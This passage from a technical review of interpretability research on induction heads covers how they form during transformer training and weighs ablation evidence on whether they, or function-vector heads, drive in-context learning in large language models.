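A scalar version of their toy model shows why clamping works. Suppose a model has to learn three numbers whose product is 1, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. The slope for $a$ has size $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If $a$ starts at 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Without clamping, each slope stays small until the other numbers grow, so the loss stays flat and then falls quickly. If clamping the other parts turns a sudden change into a smooth one, the part still learning is probably a single component.

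| Part clamped at its ideal values | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| None | Sudden change, lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Sudden change of similar shape |
| The whole previous-token head | Sharper change, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying by the induction head | Short plateau, then a change of about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and matching | Smooth |
| Previous-token head and copying | Nearly smooth |

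Singh and colleagues concluded that the previous-token head, the match between queries and keys, and copying interact to produce the phase change. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two, and many researchers had assumed that copying was easy to learn. They also showed that adding more image classes made matching slower to learn but not copying, while adding more labels made copying slower to learn but not matching.

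Their models differed from the 2022 circuit in two ways. V-composition had a non-trivial role, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found it unimportant. The wiring was also many-to-many, and each of three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point, although that head alone could reach 98 per cent. The other induction heads compensated for its removal, as they seem to in some larger models.

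Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, went further towards a full theory. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of weight space. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the formation of the induction head. The accounts by Reddy and by Singh and colleagues also have three parts, but the match could be a coincidence, because one direction in weight space can change several parts of a circuit at once.

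They also found that the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple that time. This is one of the few results here that researchers could test directly in an ordinary language model.

### Counting tokens and counting pairs

In the tasks described so far, the context contains one right answer to copy. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when different tokens have followed the same token earlier in the context. They generated each sequence from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one, and drew new probabilities for every sequence. A model therefore couldn't memorise the probabilities and had to estimate them from the context.

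Suppose that in one such chain, A is followed by B with probability 0.8 and B is followed by A with probability 0.9. The model receives the sequence A B A B A A B A B A and has to predict the eleventh token. The table shows how two strategies would distribute attention.

| Position | Token | Token before it | Attention when counting tokens | Attention from an induction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
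| 1 | A | none | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | A | B | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | B | A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | A | B | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | A | A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | B | A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | A | B | 0.1 | 0 |
| 9 | B | A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | A | B | 0.1 | 0 |

A head that only counts token frequencies attends to all ten tokens equally. Six are A and four are B, so it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. An induction head attends only to the five tokens that directly follow an A. Four of those are B, so it gives B a probability of 0.8. For this chain, the induction head's prediction is the correct one.

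Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, give the general formula. If $s_T$ is the current token, the head's estimate of the probability that $s'$ comes next is:

$$\frac{\text{number of times } s' \text{ has followed } s_T}{\text{number of times any token has followed } s_T}$$

With so little data, this estimate is overconfident. If all transition probabilities were equally likely in advance, the best estimate would add 1 to the count for each possible successor, which gives B a probability of $(4+1)/(5+2)$, or 0.71. The correction matters less as the text gets longer.

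On a long sequence from this chain, predicting from token counts would give an average loss of 0.691 nats, barely below the 0.693 from giving both tokens equal probability. An induction head's loss would approach 0.418 nats. Token counts help more in chains where one token is much more common than the other.

The models in Edelman and colleagues' experiments began by giving every token equal probability, quickly learned to count tokens, and after a long plateau switched rapidly to counting pairs. A single layer can count tokens, because that needs only evenly spread attention and copying, but a one-layer model never switched to counting pairs.

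The researchers also tested whether the intermediate stage helps by training models on chains in which counting tokens was no better than guessing. These models learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain, so the easier strategy had apparently slowed learning. In a simplified model that they analysed mathematically, the first training step improves the second layer but pushes the first layer to attend to the current token instead of the previous one. Attention to the previous token starts to dominate only at the second step.

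Their analysis also predicted that, on the way to the right solution, the first layer would develop a preference for attending to tokens an odd number of positions back, even though only the previous token is useful. They found the same pattern in real two-layer transformers shortly before the final drop in loss. This is good evidence that the simplified model describes how the transformers learn, because a pattern with no use is unlikely to appear in both by chance.

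Nichani and colleagues generalised the task that Edelman and colleagues studied. In the general version, each token depends on at most one earlier token, at any distance, and the model has to learn which positions depend on which. If every token depends on the one before it, this is the original task, and the solution is an induction head. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified two-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns the right dependencies and stores them in its first attention layer.

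The proof depends on how much information tokens at different positions carry about each other, measured by $\chi^2$-mutual information. Suppose a chain has two possible tokens, and each token matches the one before it 90 per cent of the time. It then matches the token two back 82 per cent of the time and the token three back about 76 per cent of the time. The $\chi^2$-mutual information at these three distances is 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26. Information can only be lost along the chain, so the direct link is the strongest. The first layer's gradient computes this measure, so training strengthens attention to the directly linked token.

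Nichani and colleagues used the residual stream to analyze trained weights. An ordinary transformer adds every head's output to the stream, so it is hard to tell which part of the stream holds which head's output. They therefore rewrote the model to place each head's output alongside the existing stream, and proved that this form is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer. In the rewritten model, they could read directly from the trained weights that one block contained the dependencies, another matched identical tokens, and a third copied the result.

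These experiments show that one-layer models fail in practice. In 2024, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the induction task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. The proof concerns standard attention, so it doesn't conflict with the smeared-key experiment, where each key in the single layer contains information from two tokens.

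### Longer patterns

Pairs of tokens aren't enough to predict some text, because the next token depends on more than the last one. According to Nichani and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) showed that transformers can learn formal languages from examples in a prompt by counting longer sequences, using a version of the induction mechanism spread over several attention layers. Nichani and colleagues found another way, with two layers and one head for each token of context. Edelman and colleagues found similar results in training, where a model with three heads per layer learned to count single tokens, then pairs, and then to use two preceding tokens, but models with one head per layer never got beyond pairs. Models can therefore match longer sequences by using more layers or more heads, and two models that both seem to do this may do it differently.

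*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* studied this question in models trained on ordinary text, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family. It started from Akyürek and colleagues' report of heads that match two tokens, and from an induction head in the 2022 paper that seemed sensitive to context. The test sequences shuffle chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". Because "c" comes before "a" in one chunk and before "b" in another, attending to every token that followed "c" earlier isn't enough to predict the next token. Longer sequences also repeat groups of chunks, which adds another level of structure.

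Some induction heads in later layers learned, within a single sequence, to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers didn't. The same difference appeared in ordinary English. When a text mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, then contained a clue that the next "San" meant San Antonio, one late head attended more to "Antonio", while an early head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco".

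The researchers traced this ability partly to a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that attends to the previous token. A simple classifier could use the head's output to tell with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether two successive chunks were the same. When the researchers removed the head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the right context. Under the 2021 account, removing the previous-token head should have stopped the induction head from finding successors at all. The many-to-many wiring that Singh and colleagues found could explain why it did not, since other previous-token heads could still supply the basic match.

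*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) studies prompts that require a model to infer a task instead of copying an answer. Training went through three phases, each with its own circuit. At first the model ignored the examples and relied on what it had memorised. It then started attending to the examples' labels, which raised accuracy to about 75 per cent. The paper also describes an attention pattern that joins each example to its label, much as a previous-token head joins neighbouring tokens. The mechanism from 2021 therefore seems useful as a component even where induction isn't sufficient.

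### Premises and citations

The table separates results that a study needs from results that it checks again and from those it mentions without relying on them.

| Study | Uses as a premise | Checks again | Cites without relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Two-head circuit, which says what each matrix should store | Failure of one-layer models | Claim that induction heads are central to in-context learning |
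| Reddy | Two-head circuit, reduced to two numbers | Chan and colleagues' findings about training data | Bietti and colleagues' evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning |
| Edelman and colleagues | Two-head circuit, as the solution that training should reach | Bietti and colleagues' finding that the second layer learns first | Reddy's finding of sudden formation |
| Nichani and colleagues | Residual stream, two-head circuit | Whether training produces that circuit | Reddy's and Edelman and colleagues' training results |
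| Singh and colleagues | Two-head circuit, an earlier toy model of interacting parts | Phase change (confirmed), unimportance of V-composition (not confirmed) | Reddy's method of tracking the circuit during training, which shows only correlations |
| *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* | Prefix-matching test, earlier reports of heads that use more context | Role of the previous-token head | Claim that induction heads are central to in-context learning |

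All six studies would have to change if the two-head circuit were wrong, but they depend much less on one another. This may be mostly due to timing, since Nichani and colleagues list the papers by Reddy, Akyürek and colleagues, and Edelman and colleagues as concurrent with their own. Even so, the groups seem to have worked from the same starting point more than they built on one another's results.

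### Whether the results combine

Groups that shared a starting point could still produce results that don't fit together, because each chose a task it could solve, simplified the transformer in its own way, and explained the result in terms that suited that task. For example, no single model could meet the conditions of both Bietti and colleagues' argument and Nichani and colleagues' argument. As Nichani and colleagues point out, the first requires a vocabulary much larger than the length of the text, while the second requires a text much longer than the size of the vocabulary.

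The most direct conflict concerns the stage before the induction head forms. In Reddy's account, the easy strategy of guessing a label from the context helps, because it trains the classifier and so gives the attention layers something to improve. Edelman and colleagues found that the easy strategy of counting tokens hinders learning. The two results contradict each other if they are taken as general claims about whether simple solutions help models learn harder ones.

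The results of Reddy and of Edelman and colleagues are easier to reconcile at the level of the circuit. The easy strategies in both studies involve copying from the context, which Bietti and colleagues found must be learned before useful attention. In Reddy's task, copying starts out untrained, and the easy strategy trains it. In the simplified model that Edelman and colleagues analysed, copying is built in, so the easy strategy only directs the first layer to the wrong token. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. One test would be to clamp copying at its ideal values in Reddy's task. If the explanation is right, the guessing stage should then no longer help.

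The studies agree better on how training data affect each part of the circuit. Bietti and colleagues found that induction took longer to learn when any character could be a trigger, and attributed this to the attention matrices having more pairs to store. Singh and colleagues found that more classes slowed down matching. Bietti and colleagues found that fewer or rarer triggers delayed learning, probably because the output matrix saw fewer examples, and Singh and colleagues found that more labels, each appearing less often, slowed down copying. The two groups used different data and methods but traced similar delays to the same parts. Reddy's finding that more classes made his model more likely to use the context only appears to conflict with these results. His model could also memorise the answers, which becomes harder with more classes, while Singh and colleagues' task ruled out memorising.

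The objection is right about the details of the proofs, many of which hold only under their own assumptions, but it is too strong for the results in general. The results combine when researchers describe them in terms of the parts of the shared circuit, but mostly don't when researchers present them as general lessons about learning.

### Back to ordinary language models

Recent studies of models trained on ordinary text give some support to the small-model accounts. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* looked for the training examples that contributed most to induction heads. These examples were spread evenly through training, rather than clustered around the phase change as they should be if it happened because the model suddenly met the right data. Influential examples from earlier or later stages also worked when researchers moved them into the window from step 1,400 to step 1,500, when the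 heads were emerging. In Pythia, that is roughly 3 billion tokens into training, within the range that Olsson and colleagues reported. The heads kept developing even when 95 per cent of the examples in that window were masked. We would expect this steady progress underneath a sudden change if several parts improve gradually and become useful only together.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that induction appeared by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, it was already present at the first published checkpoint, at 20 billion. These points are somewhat later than the 2022 window, but with only ten checkpoints per model, the study couldn't time the change precisely. Most of the heads that did induction at the end of training had appeared within about the first 1 per cent of training.

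However, many other heads, including some of the strongest, did induction for a while and then stopped. The small-model theories do little to explain this, because they describe how a circuit forms and generally don't cover training after the model has solved its task. The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found suggests why a model can do without a strong induction head, but not why the head stops doing induction.

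Chance may also affect which circuit forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a three-layer transformer 12 times on pairs of tokens that could be learned only from context, changing only the random seed. It identified three induction circuits that compete during training and tracked which one prevailed in each run. A three-layer model can arrange the two steps of induction in more than one way, and ordinary language models have many more layers. A theory could therefore correctly predict when induction will appear without predicting which circuit a given model will form.

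## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads do more than copy repeated text, and that they supply most in-context learning in transformers of any size. If outside groups were studying the same thing as Anthropic, they should have been able to test this claim and correct it where it was wrong.

### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

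A head that copied only exact repeats could hardly explain most in-context learning. The hypothesis is therefore that large models contain circuits that work like the simple induction circuit but match loosely. Given A\* B\* … A, where A\* only resembles A, such a circuit would predict something that resembles B\*. In word-by-word translation, for example, A\* and A could be the same word in two languages.

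"In-context learning" already had two meanings. Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3, used it for few-shot learning, in which a model sees some worked examples of a task in its prompt and then does the task on a new case. Kaplan and colleagues looked instead at how much easier later tokens in a text are to predict than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues explained the difference and chose the second meaning, because it didn't depend on a choice of tasks. Their measure, which Yin and Steinhardt later named the token-loss difference, is

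$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss at the $t$-th token. They picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and reported that other positions led to the same conclusions.

This measure can rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If damage to the model raises these losses to 3.5 and 2.9, the difference grows to 0.6, even though the model predicts both tokens worse. Something like this happened in the 2022 ablations, where removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. The researchers' explanation was that a model can predict some tokens either in the ordinary way or from context, so context matters more once ordinary prediction is damaged.

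In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change until the end of training. There were no ablations for the full-scale models. The cost of removing every head in turn grows with roughly the 4/3 power of model size, so a model 1,000 times larger would cost about 10,000 times as much to test. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence accordingly:

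| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads supply some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads supply most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also warned that their case was stronger for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training, because other mechanisms could take over without changing the token-loss difference. Their data gave some reason to worry about this, since the difference barely changed after the phase change or with model size. But few-shot accuracy improves with model size, and Yin and Steinhardt found that it keeps improving throughout training, so the 2022 measure barely reflects whatever drives those improvements.

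### Early tests in large models

Outside groups soon tested the few-shot version of the claim. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues studied OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta. They could remove up to 70 per cent of its attention heads with little loss of accuracy across a range of tasks, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024). Mostly the same heads mattered across tasks and numbers of examples, and some of these heads had high prefix-matching scores. This overlap only suggested that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, because Bansal and colleagues didn't remove the induction heads to measure the effect.

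Crosbie and Shutova ran that experiment in two models. One task was to label letter sequences "Foo" or "Bar" depending on whether they had a repeating pattern, such as "X H X H", or were random. The table gives the percentage accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50.

| Model | Intact | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% of heads at random |
|---|---|---|---|
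| Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 |

In Llama-3-8B, 1 per cent of the heads is about ten. The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so depth can't explain the difference.

On ordinary language tasks, the researchers measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. Removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads from Llama-3-8B cut this gain by 63.8 per cent on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads left the model slightly less accurate with the examples than without them. On a hate speech task, however, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

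These are big effects, in models far larger than any Anthropic's researchers had ablated. They are the best evidence for the few-shot version of the hypothesis. However, the right label on these tasks is normally among the examples, so a model can get the answer by copying it. Crosbie and Shutova also didn't check whether the tasks relied on another function of the heads they removed.

### Function vectors

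Todd and colleagues and, independently, Hendel and colleagues described a mechanism that represents the task instead of copying from the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Certain heads, called function vector (FV) heads, write a vector to the residual stream that represents the task, here roughly "name the capital". If researchers add this vector to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples, the model often does the task anyway.

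The shuffled-answer test that Yin and Steinhardt used, described earlier, scores a head by how much its average output from correct prompts raises the probability of the right answer, $y$:

$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the probability of "Cairo" rose from 0.10 to 0.25, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt. The final score is an average over 100 prompts for each task.

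They compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size. The effects were similar in the smallest model. The researchers then removed induction heads again but spared any that were also among the top 2 per cent of FV heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. When they removed FV heads but spared the top induction heads, the models still lost a lot of accuracy.

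The results for the token-loss difference were nearly the reverse. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. This is odd, because small models provided the strongest evidence in 2022. Differences in architecture and ablation method may explain it, but nobody seems to have checked.

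The evidence for function vectors is also uneven. FV scores were low in Llama 2, the model in the study most similar to Llama-3-8B. Adding function vectors to shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in other models but failed to restore it in Pythia-2.8B.

### Why removing induction heads can damage FV heads

A single head can both copy tokens and carry part of a function vector. Ablation removes everything a head writes, so researchers who removed such a head as an induction head would attribute the whole effect to induction. The problem grows with the number of heads removed, because FV heads tend to have high induction scores, though few have the very highest. Yin and Steinhardt saw this in their first experiment, where the effects of removing the two kinds of head converged as they removed more heads.

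Ablating induction heads without sparing the top function vector (FV) heads probably overstates what induction contributes. Sparing them addresses this but may understate induction's role, because when a head's contribution to a task depends on both induction and the function vector, this control attributes all of it to the function vector.

Overlap probably doesn't explain all of Crosbie and Shutova's results, though, because the top induction heads and top FV heads didn't overlap at all in more than half of the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied. Removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads from such a model would leave all its top FV heads in place. If Llama-3-8B is like those models, something other than overlap caused its 31.6-point drop on the letter task, but neither study reports the overlap for that model.

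Removing an induction head can also affect FV heads through the residual stream, because FV heads are slightly deeper on average and can read what induction heads write. Leaving the FV heads in place doesn't control for this, since their input may still change. But if FV heads in large models relied heavily on ordinary induction heads, few-shot accuracy should have fallen in the controlled experiment, and it hardly did.

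Crosbie and Shutova used a different control and blocked the induction pattern instead of removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more damage than removal. With the top 3 per cent of heads, it lowered accuracy on the letter task by 26.9 points, compared with 15.6 for removal. This is good evidence that the attention pattern matters, but it doesn't separate induction from function vectors. The induction pattern attends to the token after an earlier colon, which is a label, and a head that infers the task from the examples probably has to attend to the labels too.

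### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The 2022 hypothesis relied on the same heads copying literally and matching loosely. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that mostly different heads do these jobs. They distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

Their test uses words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat this word, a head that copies one token should raise the probability of "w". A head that carries the whole word should also raise the probability of "ax" one step later. The researchers took a prompt in which the word was due to repeat and a corrupted prompt with nothing to copy. They inserted one head's output from the first prompt into the second, at the position just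 before the word, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. To find token induction heads, they did the same with random tokens and measured the change in probability of the immediately next token.

In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked near the top on both scores. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads tended to attend to the last token of the word, where models usually store its meaning.

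The ablations gave further evidence that the two routes are distinct. Llama-2-7B had to continue a list of words that matched an earlier list. After its top token heads were removed, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate and give synonyms. Removing its top concept heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it still copied nonsense. It could copy English words whichever set was removed, presumably because either route is enough. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated word for word.

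Damage in both directions is much stronger evidence than damage from a single ablation, because it can't be explained by one task simply being harder. The separation wasn't perfect. Some heads did both jobs, the routes were less distinct for single-token words, and the results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

These findings support the 2022 hypothesis's claim that models copy loosely as well as literally, but they count against the idea that the standard test finds the heads responsible. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described scored 0.85 for prefix matching, while the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues mention in Llama-2-7B scored at most 0.20 on a similar measure. An experiment that removes the heads with the highest induction scores would therefore leave most concept heads in place. Yin and Steinhardt showed that token induction heads add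 little to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but someone who counts concept heads as induction heads, as the 2022 wording arguably allows, could still defend a version of the hypothesis.

### Changing what models learn

Ablating heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed induction heads to develop an ability. Yin and Steinhardt found a hint that models might need them. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector (FV) heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, and they found no heads that changed in the other direction. Induction could help models develop function vectors, or these heads could do several jobs at once, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads. The researchers thought the first explanation fitted better but suggested suppressing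 induction heads during training to test it.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 42 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings, but left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same text. In the sequence A B … A B, for example, the second B was left out. The method, called HAPAX, excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's. Training on fewer tokens did not cause the drop. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model, 93.5 per cent for a model with the same number of tokens excluded at random, and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model.

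They then tested the models on 34 few-shot tasks that they call abstractive, because the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the prompt. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct answer can appear among the examples by chance. They therefore also used prompts that excluded the correct answer. The table gives average percentage accuracy.

| Prompts | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
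|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Right answer never among the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |

FV heads still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for these tasks. This is the best evidence that broad few-shot ability doesn't depend on the usual burst of induction heads. It doesn't show that a model could have this ability without any induction heads, since about a third of the copying ability survived. The main comparison also used only one training run per method, though two 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

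The HAPAX model's lead in the second row probably exaggerates its ability to learn tasks. When A comes up again in a text, HAPAX training counts only continuations that haven't followed A before, so the model learns to avoid earlier continuations. Avoiding them helps when the right answer is never among the examples. It may also explain why the model averaged only 9.4 per cent on three sentence-level tasks with standard prompts, while the ordinary model averaged 39.2 per cent.

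The study's results for the token-loss difference weaken the 2022 argument more. The ordinary model showed the familiar jump, while the HAPAX model got worse on this measure during training, although it learned the abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction couldn't predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models did about equally well. So the sudden improvement that first suggested the hypothesis seems to have been mostly an improvement in copying.

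*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* made the opposite change by giving models extra training on copying. It mixed short snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the original or reverse order. The share of snippets started high and gradually fell to zero, while total compute stayed the same. At 1 billion parameters, the best of these models scored 24.3 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 24.2 per cent for a model trained only on natural text. The natural-text model did best on a set of simpler few-shot tasks.

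The researchers then removed the top induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the simpler tasks.

| Model size | Natural text only: induction heads | Natural text only: random heads | With copying snippets: induction heads | With copying snippets: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
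| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The paper concludes that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it. That is plausible for the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters, however, the natural-text model had the earlier and stronger induction heads, so its greater dependence on them is unsurprising. Many of the heads selected for ablation also did little induction, the ablations didn't exclude FV heads, and a 17 per cent improvement from removing random heads suggests a lot of noise. The more reliable finding is that extra training on copying didn't consistently improve few-shot learning.

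### Patterns and ordered recall

Induction heads matter much more when the prompt contains the answer. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* tested Llama-3.1-8B on letter tasks like those of Crosbie and Shutova. Removing three or more of the top induction heads lowered recall (the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly) by 75 to 77 points.

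This drop is much larger than the 31.6 points of accuracy that Llama-3-8B lost without its top ten heads, but the measures differ. Patterned sequences make up only half of the test, so if recall on them falls by 76 points and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 38. Recall on the random sequences rose at first, which brings the two results even closer. Two groups working with closely related models therefore broadly agree.

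The same study looked at repetition neurons, which are MLP neurons that become more active once a text starts repeating itself. Removing them from the last layers lowered recall by up to 60 points, while removing them from the early or middle layers had little effect. So induction heads are only part of the mechanism, even on tasks that suit them.

Bajaj and colleagues (2026) tested ordered recall with prompts that contained lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and ended with a new list for the model to reproduce. They measured the probability that the model followed each letter with the correct next one. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, this probability fell from 0.98 to 0.28 after they removed 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 after they removed 50 random heads. In some other conditions, removing random heads lowered it as much or more. For example, the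 base version of Llama scored 0.54 without 25 induction heads and 0.46 without 25 random heads.

The random heads were also not a fair sample of the other heads, because the researchers chose them from outside the top 300 by induction score. This probably excluded most FV heads from the control group, and some FV heads may have been among the induction heads. The study supports a role for high-scoring heads in ordered recall but can't show that induction is the only reason they matter.

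Another of its experiments shows that a model with induction heads doesn't always use them. When 500 words in random order were followed by a repeat of one of them, the base version of Llama gave the word that had originally come next a probability of only 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for an even guess among the 500. Yet the same model copied lists almost perfectly after seeing examples. The model must be inferring from the examples that copying is the task. A function vector could represent that task, but the study didn't test this.

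### Grown and looped models

The most recent study also suggests that the importance of induction heads depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary transformers with two other designs. A grown model starts with few layers and gains more during training by duplicating some of them. A looped model passes its input through the same block of layers more than once. The largest models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

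A separate group that trained its own models followed Yin and Steinhardt's procedure, including the control for overlap, and replicated their overall result in all three designs. Removing FV heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference.

But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary model on both measures. With 9 per cent of heads removed, the harm from losing FV heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing through the text. In the grown and looped models, losing induction heads eventually did more harm than losing FV heads.

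In the grown model, the top 12 induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them came from two of those four. Removing the top heads therefore removes several heads with a shared origin at once, which may leave fewer substitutes than in an ordinary model. Whatever the reason, induction heads probably do not account for the same share of in-context learning in every transformer.

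### How much of the disagreement is about facts

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the two meanings of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusions differ from earlier ones, and Kapl and colleagues' results support this explanation. Induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference, while FV heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. Two papers can therefore agree on the experimental results but disagree about whether induction heads drive in-context learning.

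Even on the 2022 measure, nobody has confirmed the original claim for large models. Showing that induction heads matter more than FV heads doesn't show that they supply most of the improvement. Confirming the claim would require removing induction heads from a large model and finding that more than half of the token-loss difference disappears as a result.

Yin and Steinhardt's study and Crosbie and Shutova's both used few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain their conflict either. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. Crosbie and Shutova's tasks had answers such as "Foo" and "Bar", which the model could copy from the examples. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks came from a collection by Todd and colleagues, which supplied 26 of the abstractive tasks that Şahin and colleagues used. Induction heads could plausibly matter for copying a label and FV heads for naming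 a capital. But this is still a guess, because the two studies also used different models, numbers of heads and controls.

Other groups corrected Anthropic's largest claim, and shared tests made this much easier. Yin and Steinhardt could compute the induction score with public software and the token-loss difference from its published definition, then compare both with few-shot accuracy in the same models. Şahin and colleagues used the same score and showed what the token-loss difference was measuring. Kapl and colleagues reused the entire procedure on new designs. Anthropic had also graded its evidence, which helped other researchers see that the claim about large models had the weakest support.

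A more precise answer isn't yet possible because studies use different rules to select which heads to remove. One study reports a collapse after removing three heads, and another reports little effect after removing up to a fifth of all heads while sparing the top FV heads. These results may be compatible, but checking would require running both procedures on the same tasks. An obvious place to start would be to repeat the letter and language tasks on Llama-3-8B with the top FV heads spared, and report the token-loss difference for the same ablations.
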